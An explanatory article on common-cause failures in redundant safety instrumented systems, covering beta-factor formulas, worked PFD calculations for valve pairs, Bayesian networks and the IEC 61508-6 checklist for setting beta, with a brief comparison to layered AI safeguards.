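# Common-cause failure in redundant safety systems: beta-factor models, Bayesian networks and their use for AI safeguards

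## Redundant shutdown systems and failures with a shared cause

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms hold gas and liquid under pressure, and a control system keeps that pressure within limits. When a disturbance is too large or too sudden for the control system, or the control system fails, a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) must bring the plant to a safe state, usually by stopping the flow. An SIS consists of sensors, logic that interprets their signals, and final elements, such as valves, that act on the process.

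Any of these parts can fail, so designers often install two or three where one would do. This redundancy works well against failures that strike one part at a time, but much less well against a common-cause failure (CCF), in which a single cause disables several of the duplicates together. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 nuclear safety study, and notes that nearly every standard on functional safety now requires designers to take them into account. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they place several safeguards around one model, such as a filter on requests and a monitor on answers, and want to say how much protection the safeguards give together.

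### An overpressure shutdown, from sensor to valve

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a typical shutdown. A pressure transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and sends the reading to a logic solver, a controller reserved for safety functions. If the pressure passes a "high high" limit, which lies above the level at which operators receive an alarm, the logic solver sends a command to a small electric valve called a solenoid valve. The solenoid valve changes position, and the much larger shutdown valve closes. This chain from one measurement to one protective action is a safety instrumented function. A single safety instrumented system (SIS) may carry out many such functions, all through the same controller.

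Engineers often design the command as an "off" signal. In many designs, a spring closes the shutdown valve when it loses power, so a broken cable stops production without endangering anybody. Engineers call this a safe failure. A dangerous failure prevents the protective action, for example when the transmitter reads too low or the valve sticks open. The classification depends on the use, since a valve that fails to close is dangerous only where safety requires it to close.

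A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for these systems, defines low-demand mode as operation with no more than one demand a year on average, and an overpressure shutdown normally operates in this mode. The shutdown valve may therefore stay open for many months, during which a stuck valve looks the same as a working one.

### Hidden failures, proof tests and the PFD

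Automatic self-tests find some dangerous failures soon after they occur. According to Lundteigen, they often catch 80 to 99 per cent of the dangerous failures in a safety controller and 70 to 90 per cent of those in sensors, but frequently none of those in shutdown valves. A failure that disables the safety function and escapes the self-tests is called a dangerous undetected (DU) failure. It stays hidden until the function is needed or until a crew does a proof test, a periodic check that the equipment still works. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), written for the research institute SINTEF, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Crews there typically tested once a year, so a valve that stuck the day after a test could go unnoticed for almost a year.

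The usual measure of this exposure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a textbook chapter by Marvin Rausand, defines PFD(t) as the probability that the system cannot perform its safety function at time t, whether or not a demand happens to come at that moment. Just after a perfect test the value is close to zero. It then climbs, because a hidden failure has had more time to arise, and it drops back at the next test. For most purposes engineers use the average over a test interval of length τ:

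PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

The formula assumes that each test, with any repair that follows, leaves the equipment as good as new. Where demands are brief, the average PFD multiplied by the frequency of demands gives the frequency of hazardous events, which are demands that the function fails to stop. The PFD can therefore be used to state how much risk a safety function removes.

The standards divide the required performance into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A hazard and risk analysis determines which level a function needs, and the designer must then show that the function's PFD lies within the band for that level.

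| SIL | Average PFD, low-demand mode | Demands on which the function may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in 100, up to just under 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 1,000, up to just under 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 10,000, up to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000, up to just under 1 in 10,000 |

Process plants usually rely on several systems in turn, and SIL 1 or SIL 2 is often enough for each. SIL 3 is less common there.

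### Channels and voting

A channel is an element or group of elements that can independently carry out the function, or its part of the function. Engineers describe an arrangement of N channels as MooN ("M out of N") if at least M of them must work. Two pressure transmitters form a 1oo2 group if a high reading from either one triggers the shutdown. Three transmitters often form a 2oo3 group, in which the logic solver acts when two of them report high pressure.

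Shutdown valves need no voting logic, because the piping layout determines their voting arrangement. Two valves in series are always 1oo2, since closing either one stops the flow.

A MooN group tolerates up to N − M dangerous channel failures. A 1oo2 group and a 2oo3 group can therefore each survive one such failure, while a 2oo2 group can survive none. Unlike a 1oo2 group, a 2oo3 group also does not shut the plant down when one channel gives a faulty high reading.

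How much this tolerance is worth depends on how the failures are related. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that channels 1 and 2 are in a failed state. The probability that both have failed is

Pr(E₁ and E₂) = Pr(E₁ | E₂) · Pr(E₂)

where Pr(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that channel 1 has failed given that channel 2 has. If the two failures are independent, this conditional probability is simply Pr(E₁), and the product of two small numbers is a very small number. If the channels share a cause of failure, the conditional probability can be many times larger than Pr(E₁). In the extreme case it approaches one, and the second channel then adds almost nothing.

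### What counts as a common-cause failure

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that there is still no generally accepted definition of a CCF after almost five decades of study. Existing definitions agree that two or more channels must fail within a short time of each other because of one shared cause, but they differ on how much damage must follow. Under IEC 61508, an event is a CCF only if the whole system fails as a result. Hauge and colleagues drop that condition. They record a CCF when a shared cause disables two channels of a 2oo4 group, even though the group can still do its work, because the event is evidence about how the channels depend on each other.

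The "short time" also needs interpretation. A natural choice is the proof-test interval because, as Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, if two redundant valves fail within the same interval, the crew may have no opportunity to find and repair one before the other fails. The failures need not be simultaneous. A shock such as a lightning strike can disable both channels at once, while heat or vibration may wear them down over weeks. Hauge and colleagues counted only failures that were discovered in the same test or at the same time in operation. This excludes cases where a crew repairs one component without removing the cause, and a similar component fails for the same reason a year later.

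Three other kinds of event resemble a CCF closely enough to cause trouble in calculations.

**Failure of a shared component.** Two transmitters that feed one logic solver both become useless when the logic solver fails, even though neither transmitter has a fault. Such dependence is easier to recognise on a drawing than in failure records. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where several emergency shutdown valves needed hydraulic power to close. During a shutdown, some closed more slowly than the requirements allowed. At first this looked like a typical common-cause failure, because several similar valves had failed in the same way at the same time. The shutdown had taken place during a fire, so investigators looked further and found that the valves drew their power from the same hydraulic unit, which had just been completely overhauled and flushed. Air had probably remained in the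 hydraulic lines and slowed the valves.

The reliability model should then ideally show the hydraulic unit as a separate failure source, because the unit has its own failure rate and maintenance, and a third valve on the same supply would have been just as slow. An analyst who includes the unit in the model and also puts the event among the valves' common-cause failures counts the event twice.

In practice, the boundary is partly a matter of convention. The same SINTEF study counted ten failures of blowdown valves, which release gas from the process in an emergency, as one CCF event, although all ten resulted from low air pressure after a leak in the supply tubing. Rausand and Lundteigen likewise list shared equipment and loss of hydraulic power among the specific causes that an analyst may include in a CCF model. Either convention can work if the analyst uses the same one in both the data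 and the model.

In a **cascading failure**, the failure of one component changes the conditions for another and causes it to fail too. For example, when one of two pumps sharing a load stops, the other has to deliver the whole flow and can overheat. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, excludes such failures from its definition of a CCF, which covers only failures that are not consequences of each other. Hauge and colleagues did not set out to collect cascading failures, which fit badly into the available CCF models and are very hard to identify in maintenance notifications.

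A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation, software or procedure, and recurs under the same conditions. It may so far have affected only one channel. At one of the SINTEF installations, a single valve failed because somebody had adjusted it wrongly during maintenance. The same people and procedures served other valves, so the mistake could have spread, but nobody found that it had. Hauge and colleagues call this a potential common-cause failure (CCF). They use such cases to look for weak points, but do not give them the same weight as actual CCFs when estimating how often CCFs occur. In another case in their records, eleven shutdown valves failed to close because they were designed to open on failure and had been installed where valves that close on failure were needed.

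### Root cause and coupling factor

An analyst explains a CCF by identifying its root cause and its coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason a component failed, one whose correction would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is the shared feature that exposes all the components to that cause, which explains why the others failed too.

Suppose one technician calibrates all the level transmitters on a vessel and makes the same error on each. The root cause is the calibration error, perhaps from an unclear procedure. The coupling factor is that the same person adjusted every transmitter with the same method. If a different technician with different equipment had calibrated each one, the error would probably have affected only one transmitter. The coupling factor does not cause a failure by itself, since a careful technician may calibrate all the transmitters for years without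 harm, but it allows the same error to occur on every transmitter.

The root cause and the coupling have different remedies. Better training addresses the root cause, and it also prevents calibration errors that would have affected only one transmitter. Physical separation and the use of different types of equipment weaken the coupling, which may be the only option when the cause is sea spray or cold weather. However, Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians become less familiar with each device when a plant has many kinds, which can introduce new human errors.

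Records often omit the root cause of a failure. When a valve stuck in a test, crews on the installations in the SINTEF study would clean and lubricate it until it moved again, but they seldom found out why it had stuck. Replacing a failed detector with another of the same type similarly leaves both the coupling and the cause of the failure in place.

### Random and systematic failures in the calculation

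*Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that IEC 61508 also classifies failures by their cause. A random hardware failure results from degradation such as corrosion or fatigue and occurs at an unpredictable time, so a failure rate can describe it. A systematic failure results from an existing fault. If two identical controllers have the same programming error, both give the wrong output when they receive the input that triggers it.

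The standards use the PFD calculation for random hardware failures and address systematic failures separately, mainly through requirements for how people specify, design, program, test, document and maintain the system. NTNU describes these requirements as qualitative, with a more detailed examination when a supplier claims a higher SIL. In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) gives the fact that reliability assessments cannot always incorporate systematic faults as a reason for the separation. Showing that a function meets SIL 3 therefore requires more than a PFD in the SIL 3 band.

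Systematic faults can look random in field data. Lundteigen explains that crews often repair the damage without removing the fault, so it returns at irregular times. She expects these faults to influence the failure rates observed in plants more than any other factor. Manufacturers leave them out of their own rates because they cannot know how a customer will install and use the device. Anyone who reads a PFD should therefore check whether its failure rate came from a manufacturer's certificate or from a plant.

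Many causes of common-cause failures (CCFs) are plainly systematic, such as undersized actuators on two redundant valves, yet an analyst must include CCFs in the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Analysts most often do this with the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that they assume to come from a common cause. This single number covers all shared causes without specifying any of them.

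### A Bayesian network with three nodes

The alternative is to name the shared causes in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node represents a variable, each arrow shows that one variable depends directly on another, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a probability table.

The calibration example needs three nodes. Node C is the cause: the technician either made a calibration error or did not. Nodes A and B are two transmitters, each of which either detects high pressure or misses it. One arrow runs from C to A and another from C to B. The table for C holds the probability of a calibration error. The table for A holds two probabilities of missing high pressure, one for the case with a calibration error and one for the case without, and the table for B does the same. Writing A and B for the events that each transmitter misses high pressure, and C for the event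 that the technician made an error, the probability of a double failure is

Pr(A and B) = Pr(C) · Pr(A | C) · Pr(B | C) + Pr(not C) · Pr(A | not C) · Pr(B | not C)

Within each case, the formula multiplies the two transmitters' probabilities. It can do so because the failures are conditionally independent, meaning that they are related only while the state of their shared cause is uncertain. Suppose a test shows that transmitter A cannot detect high pressure, and nobody knows how the calibration went. The result makes a calibration error more likely, which gives the crew good reason to suspect transmitter B as well. If the crew had already checked the technician's work and knew that it was wrong, they would already have had that reason to suspect B, and A's failure would add nothing to it.

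The diagram also shows related kinds of dependence separately. A shared hydraulic unit is a node with an arrow to every valve it serves, and a cascading failure is an arrow from one component to the next.

However, conditional independence is an assumption that holds only if the network includes every important shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that can fail together either because they are miscalibrated or because solids plug the common tap through which both measure the pressure. A network with only the calibration node would treat failures from a plugged tap as independent and so underestimate the probability that both sensors fail.

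## Calculating the failure probability of a redundant pair with a beta factor

Fleming (1974) introduced the beta factor in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, a report for the American reactor company General Atomic. Engineers then usually wrote "common mode" where they now write "common cause". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 guide that Fleming co-wrote, describes the beta factor as the first model that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies.

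The model splits the failure rate of a channel into two parts. If λ is the rate at which one channel suffers dangerous undetected (DU) failures, then

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model splits each channel's total failure rate λ into two parts. Failures that affect only that channel occur at the rate (1 − β)λ. Failures from a shared cause, which affect every channel in the group, occur at the rate βλ.

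β is a fraction of channel failures, which differs from a fraction of events. Suppose the records for a number of valve pairs contain 38 events in which one valve failed and one event in which both did. The valves failed 40 times in all, and two of those 40 failures had a common cause, so β is 5 per cent.

The guide gives practical reasons for the model's popularity. Analysts can usually find a total failure rate in general data sources. They can estimate β using only the numbers of single and multiple failures, without counting the tests and demands that the equipment passed, which plants seldom record. Estimates of β also appear to vary little between very different types of component. *Determination of Beta-factors for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Sun's master's thesis at NTNU, calls the beta-factor model the simplest and most widely used model for common-cause failures.

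### From one valve to two

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the failure probability of a redundant group from a reliability block diagram (RBD). The function works as long as a path of working blocks connects one side of the diagram to the other. Two redundant valves appear as parallel blocks because either one can complete the path. The common cause appears as an extra block that does not correspond to any piece of equipment. This block is in series with the parallel pair because its failure breaks every path.

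The derivation starts with one valve. If DU failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the valve has failed by time t after a perfect test is 1 − e^(−λt). This is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The average over a test interval of length τ is

PFD (one valve) ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

For two valves in a 1oo2 arrangement, there are two ways to lose the function. Both valves may fail separately. Each has done so by time t with probability (1 − β)λt, and because these failures are independent, the probability for both is the square of that:

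Independent term = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ ((1 − β)λt)² dt = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

Alternatively, the shared cause may strike. In the diagram this is the failure of a single block with the rate βλ, so the result has the same form as for one valve:

Common-cause term = βλτ/2

The pair fails if either of these happens, so the analyst adds them:

PFD (pair) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The addition double-counts the rare case in which both happen within one interval. This makes no practical difference at the failure rates of ordinary safety equipment.

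### Why the independent term has a 3 in it

Squaring one valve's average PFD of λτ/2 gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low by a quarter for the pair, because the average of a varying quantity's square is larger than the square of its average. The crew tests both valves at the same time, so their failure probabilities rise together. Just before the next test, each valve's probability is twice its average, and the probability that both have failed is four times the squared average. The low values early in the interval do not offset this.

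The 3 also follows from the length of the outage. If both valves fail at random moments within the same interval, those moments divide the interval into three parts of equal average length, and both valves are down only during the last part. The probability that both fail within the interval is about (λτ)², and they are then down together for a third of it on average, which gives an average failure probability of about (λτ)²/3.

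So even at β = 0 the two valves have something in common, namely the time since their last test.

### A worked example

In this example, two shutdown valves in series each have a rate of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ DU failures per hour and are proof tested once a year, so τ = 8,760 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same values of λ and τ to show how rarely DU failures appear. A single component passes about 56 yearly tests on average before one reveals a failure, and a plant with 25 such components will have a failure about every second year on average.

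Here λτ is 0.01752, so λt approximates the failure probability to within about one per cent. The formula gives the following results.

| | Independent term | Common-cause term | PFD | SIL band | Improvement over one valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | – | – | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | – |
| Pair, β = 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 86 times |
| Pair, β = 5% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 17 times |
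| Pair, β = 12% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 8 times |

If the valves failed independently, adding the second one would reduce the function's probability of failure by a factor of 86. With β at 5 per cent, the factor is 17, and it could never exceed 1/β, or 20, however rarely the valves failed on their own. For this pair, the common-cause term is larger than the independent term once β passes about 1.1 per cent.

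At a β of 12 per cent, the pair drops from the SIL 3 band into SIL 2. The boundary lies at a β of about 10.5 per cent, but nobody can estimate β that precisely from the evidence. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) caution that the results of such calculations are not true values, but a basis for comparing designs and following performance over time. A pair with a calculated PFD of 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ is technically in the SIL 3 band, but it would be unwise to treat it as safely inside.

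The average PFD is also the fraction of time for which the function is unavailable. For one valve this is 77 hours a year, and for the pair with β at 5 per cent it is less than five hours. The pair's figure is an average over rare, long outages. Under the model, a common cause disables the pair about once in 1,100 years, and the valves then stay disabled for six months on average. A plant therefore cannot check β by watching its own two valves, and analysts must take it from checklists or from data pooled across many installations.

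### The fuller formula in IEC 61508-6

The short formula omits repair time and the failures that automatic self-tests detect. Annex B of IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) includes both. The annex is informative, so it gives examples of suitable methods but does not require their use. A new edition is in preparation, and the German draft, VDE's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), was open to objections until 1 July 2026. The formula below is from the 2010 edition.

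The 61508 Association is a cross-industry group of companies that apply the standard. Its workshop material, *SIL Calculations* (2024), covers the formula for a 1oo2 group:

PFD = 2[(1 − β_D)λ_DD + (1 − β)λ_DU]² · t_CE · t_GE + β_D · λ_DD · MTTR + β · λ_DU · (T₁/2 + MRT)

The two average downtimes in it are

t_CE = (λ_DU/λ_D)(T₁/2 + MRT) + (λ_DD/λ_D) · MTTR

t_GE = (λ_DU/λ_D)(T₁/3 + MRT) + (λ_DD/λ_D) · MTTR

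| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ_DU | Rate of dangerous undetected failures, written λ in the short formula |
| λ_DD | Rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect |
| λ_D | Total rate of dangerous failures, λ_DU + λ_DD |
| β, β_D | Common-cause fraction of the undetected and of the detected failures |
| T₁ | Proof-test interval, written τ in the short formula |
| MRT | Mean repair time after a proof test has revealed a failure |
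| MTTR | Mean time to restoration after a detected failure |
| t_CE | Average downtime of one failed channel |
| t_GE | Average downtime of the group once both channels have failed |

Inside the square brackets, the workshop slides print λ_DU where the formula here has λ_DD, but the slides' numerical results agree with this version.

The first term covers independent failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain it as a frequency multiplied by a duration. If we ignore the common-cause fractions, a first failure occurs at the rate 2λ_D, because either channel may fail first. The failed channel then stays down for t_CE on average, and the probability that the other channel fails during that time is λ_D · t_CE. The pair therefore goes down at the rate 2λ_D² · t_CE and stays down for t_GE. The factors (1 − β_D) and (1 − β) remove the common-cause failures, which have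 their own terms.

The term β_D · λ_DD · MTTR covers common-cause failures that the self-tests detect. Both channels are down only until the crew restores them, which may take hours or days. The last term covers common-cause failures that the self-tests miss. These stay hidden for half a test interval on average, and the channels then stay down for the repair time as well.

If there are no detected failures and repairs take no time, t_CE becomes τ/2 and t_GE becomes τ/3. The independent term is then 2((1 − β)λ)² · τ/2 · τ/3, which equals ((1 − β)λτ)²/3, as in the short formula.

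The 61508 Association applies the full version to a pair of valves in a high-integrity pressure protection system. Each assembly consists of a shutdown valve and its solenoid valve, with λ_DU = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and λ_DD = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both common-cause fractions are 10 per cent, the crew tests once a year, and a repair takes 120 hours. These inputs give average downtimes of about 3,800 hours for one channel and 2,570 hours for the pair. The terms then come out as follows:

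- independent failures: 0.99 × 10⁻⁴
- detected common causes: 0.05 × 10⁻⁴
- undetected common causes: 9.45 × 10⁻⁴

The total is 1.05 × 10⁻³. With the same λ_DU and β, the short formula gives 1.01 × 10⁻³, about 4 per cent less. Moving β from 10 to 11 per cent would change the result by about twice as much, so for valves that crews can repair within days, the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of β.

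Long repairs can raise the PFD considerably, especially if the crew has to take both channels out of service to work on one. The Annex B formula assumes that the working channel remains available. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate a case where it does not, for a pair with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and month-long repairs. Hidden independent failures contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the PFD, while the months without protection contribute 1.46 × 10⁻³, over fifty times as much. This second contribution disappears if the operator stops the plant during the repair, because there is then no hazard to protect against.

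### From the valve pair to the whole function

The SIL bands in the worked example are only those that the valves' PFD would allow. A SIL applies to the complete safety function, which also includes the sensors and the logic solver. If the sensors, logic solver and valves fail independently and rarely, the function's PFD is close to the sum of their PFDs. Anything that can disable all of them at once, such as a shared power supply, needs a separate block in series, which adds its own PFD to the sum.

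In the 61508 Association's example, the valve pair contributes 1.05 × 10⁻³ to the function's PFD, the three pressure transmitters together contribute 2.36 × 10⁻⁴, and the logic solver contributes 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The total PFD is 1.29 × 10⁻³, and the valves account for about four fifths of it.

If the pair from the worked example replaces those valves, the function has a PFD of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ with β at 5 per cent, which is within the SIL 3 band. With β at 10 per cent, the pair's own PFD of 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ is still within the band, but the function's PFD rises to 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is outside it. The valves therefore cannot use the whole SIL 3 allowance, because the sensors also add to the function's PFD.

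To claim a SIL, a designer must meet the architectural constraints in IEC 61508 as well as the PFD target. Alizadeh and Sriramula explain in *Impact of Common Cause Failure on Reliability Performance* that these constraints limit the SIL a designer may claim for a subsystem, partly according to its hardware fault tolerance, the number of failures it can survive. A 1oo2 pair has a fault tolerance of one whatever the value of β, so it can meet this requirement and still miss its PFD target, as it does here with β at 12 per cent. A single valve with a very low failure rate may meet the PFD target but have too little fault tolerance.

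### What the beta factor takes for granted

The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) advises reading widely to understand the pitfalls of relying on unrealistic assumptions. Some assumptions, such as constant failure rates and perfect tests, are common to PFD calculations in general. The beta factor adds four more, and an analyst should check each against the equipment being assessed.

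This calculation applies to two valves with the same failure rate λ, and β is a fraction of that rate. If the valves have different rates λ₁ and λ₂, the independent part becomes λ₁λ₂τ²/3 at β = 0, but the common-cause part is ambiguous. For example, if one valve has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the other 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 5 per cent gives a common-cause rate of either 10⁻⁷ or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. An event that disables both valves can have only one rate, so the analyst needs an extra rule to decide which to use.

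The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables all the channels together. For a pair, the formula remains correct even if a shared cause disables only one valve, because the analyst counts that event as a single failure. The assumption has more effect in larger groups, which need their own corrections. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, common-cause events in nuclear plants did not always fail every redundant component, but the model only slightly overstated the failure probability for groups of up to about three or four.

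The formula also assumes that a common-cause failure disables both valves at the same moment. If corrosion disables the second valve a month after the first, both valves are disabled for a month less than the formula assumes, so it again overestimates the failure probability.

The same β applies to every cause of failure and throughout the life of the plant, whether the last overhaul was a week or eleven months ago. The formula has no term for coupling factors such as a shared technician, so if two plants with identical valves differ in these factors, the analyst has to judge the difference and adjust β by hand.

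Finally, the model calculates the common-cause rate as β times the total failure rate λ, so any change in λ changes the common-cause rate by the same percentage. This is convenient when an analyst has a failure rate for a new valve but no record of its common-cause failures. The estimate can be quite wrong when the plant changes something that affects only independent failures or only common-cause failures. Comparing it with a Bayesian network that includes the specific causes of failure can show the size of the error.

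### What testing and better valves can reduce

In the short formula, λ and τ appear only as the product λτ, so halving either one divides the independent term by four and the common-cause term by two. With β at 12 per cent, testing the example valves every six months would lower the PFD from 1.13 × 10⁻³ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, back into the SIL 3 band. Nearly all of that gain comes from the common-cause term, because it was much larger to begin with. Lowering β reduces the common-cause term in proportion and slightly increases the independent one.

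Reducing the valve failure rate lowers the calculated PFD as much as shortening the test interval by the same proportion. The calculation can overstate the benefit of a better valve, however, because it assumes that common-cause failures fall in proportion to the total failure rate. Suppose β is 5 per cent and the plant buys valves that suffer half as many independent failures. The hydraulic oil, the maintenance procedure and the weather stay the same, so common causes still disable the pair at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total rate for each valve falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. An analyst who enters the new rate and keeps β at 5 per cent obtains a PFD of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, about half the old value. The correct result is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, an improvement of only 13 per cent. To obtain it from the formula, the analyst would have to raise β to 9.5 per cent, because common causes now account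 for a larger share of a smaller total.

Failure rates from manufacturers' certificates have the same problem, because they leave out systematic faults, which are among the causes most capable of disabling both valves. Five per cent of a certificate rate may therefore be far too low an estimate of the common-cause failure rate, even if five per cent of the rate observed in the field would be about right.

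More frequent tests reduce the common-cause term only as far as the tests find the failures. The 61508 Association shows the effect with a list of valve failure modes. A stroke test and a visual inspection together cover all of them except internal leakage, which makes up 15 per cent of failures and needs a leak test. The proof test therefore has a coverage of 85 per cent. The remaining failures stay hidden until the crew restores the valve to as-new condition after a longer interval T₂, and the common-cause term of the short formula becomes

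βλ[0.85 · τ/2 + 0.15 · T₂/2]

With such tests and a T₂ of ten years, the PFD of the Association's valve pair rises from 1.05 × 10⁻³ to 2.71 × 10⁻³. The 15 per cent of failures that the yearly test misses then contribute more to the PFD than the 85 per cent it finds. In that case, adding a leak test would help more than running the same incomplete test twice as often.

Staggering the tests also lowers the failure probability. If the crew tests one valve in January and the other in July, each valve still has one test a year, but the next test of either valve will reveal a common-cause failure that has disabled both. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, this staggered testing halves the effective test interval for common-cause failures, so their term falls from βλτ/2 to βλτ/4. The independent term falls by three eighths because the two valves no longer reach their highest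 failure probability at the same time. With β at 12 per cent, the PFD of the example pair drops to about 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, almost as low as with twice as many tests.

This benefit depends on the crew testing the other valve as soon as they find a failed one, as the guide's calculation assumes. If they free the stuck valve in January but don't test the other until July, a common-cause failure may leave the plant with only one working valve for six months while everyone believes it has two.

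## Setting the value of beta from checklists and field data

Analysts cannot estimate β from a plant's own two valves, so they use a checklist or field data. A checklist assigns points for measures that protect against shared causes of failure, and a table converts the total into a value of β. Analysts can also estimate β directly from failures that crews have recorded on similar equipment at many sites. This field estimate can be well above the checklist's maximum.

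### The checklist in IEC 61508-6

The usual checklist is Annex D of IEC 61508-6. IEC (2010) describes it as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures, so it does not cover a programming error that two controllers share. The annex has 37 yes-or-no questions in eight groups, as Govardhan Rao (2026) explains in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, a thesis from Mälardalen University in Sweden. Each yes earns points, which are based on engineering judgement because operating data are often unavailable.

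| Group | What the questions cover, for example |
|---|---|
| Separation and segregation | Separate cabinets and cable routes for each channel |
| Diversity and redundancy | Different technologies, design teams or maintenance staff |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity and experience | A simple, well-proven design with protection against over-voltage |
| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | Design reviews that look for common causes, and analysis of past failures |
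| Procedures and human interface | Clear written instructions for installation and maintenance |
| Competence, training and safety culture | Designers and maintainers who understand how common causes arise |
| Environmental control | Temperature, humidity and access by personnel |
| Environmental testing | Tests against the expected heat, dust, vibration and corrosion |

Each yes earns an X score and a Y score, and the annex has separate columns for logic and for sensors and final elements. The five questions on separation have these scores:

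| Measure | Logic, X | Logic, Y | Sensors and final elements, X | Sensors and final elements, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic channels on separate circuit boards | 3.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Logic channels physically separate, for example in different cabinets | 2.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Control electronics of each sensor or final element on separate boards | – | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Those electronics indoors and in separate cabinets | – | – | 2.5 | 0.5 |
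| Signal cables on separate routes all the way | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The annex has two scores because a common cause does not always disable both channels at once. If heat disables one transmitter on Monday and the other on Friday, an hourly self-test can reveal the first failure in time for the crew to act. The X score is the part of a measure's value that self-tests can increase, and the Y score is the part they cannot. Separate circuit boards earn mostly X points, presumably because overheating is likely to reach them at different times.

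### From points to a value of beta

For dangerous undetected (DU) failures, the analyst simply adds the points:

S = X + Y

For dangerous failures that self-tests detect, a factor Z increases the weight of the X points:

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

Z depends on how many dangerous failures the self-tests detect and how often they run. For sensors and final elements it has the following values.

| Dangerous failures detected | Test interval under 2 hours | 2 hours to 2 days | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 week |
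|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% to below 99% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% to below 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Logic must be tested much more often for the same value of Z, and Z is zero if its test interval is longer than five minutes. The analyst may use a value above zero only if a person or an automatic response, such as a shutdown, deals with the detected fault in time.

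The same table then converts S into β and S_D into β_D, the common-cause fraction of the detected failures.

| Score | Logic | Sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or above | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

These values apply to a 1oo2 pair and need a further correction for larger groups. According to a note to the table, the highest values are lower than analysts would normally use because the rest of the standard requires other measures against systematic failures. Using the table therefore means assuming that those measures work.

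The workshop example in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses a β of 10 per cent for the pressure transmitters, the highest value in the table. The two common-cause fractions for the logic solver's analogue input are 1 and 2 per cent.

### Scoring a pair of pressure transmitters

Suppose two pressure transmitters form a 1oo2 group. Their self-tests run every hour and detect 90 per cent of dangerous failures, so Z is 1.5. Suppose also that the answers in the seven groups other than separation earn 25 X points and 27 Y points. The transmitters' electronics are on separate circuit boards in the same cabinet, and their signal cables follow the same route.

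The separate boards add 2.5 X points and 1.5 Y points, so X is 27.5 and Y is 28.5. The score for undetected failures is 56, which gives a β of 5 per cent. For detected failures, the score is 27.5 × 2.5 + 28.5, or about 97, which gives a β_D of 2 per cent.

The engineers now consider moving the electronics into separate cabinets and rerouting the cables. The table compares this change with the present design and with one that has no separation.

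| Separation | X | Y | S | β | S_D | β_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.0 | 52.0 | 5% | 89.5 | 2% |
| Separate boards | 27.5 | 28.5 | 56.0 | 5% | 97.3 | 2% |
| Separate boards, cabinets and cable routes | 31.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 5% | 108.5 | 2% |

Neither fraction changes. The whole separation group is worth at most 10 points, while the band from 45 to 70 is 25 points wide, so a plant can spend a lot of money on separation without changing the calculated PFD. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist because several answers must usually improve before β moves to the next value. They also find some of the questions too general to answer during design.

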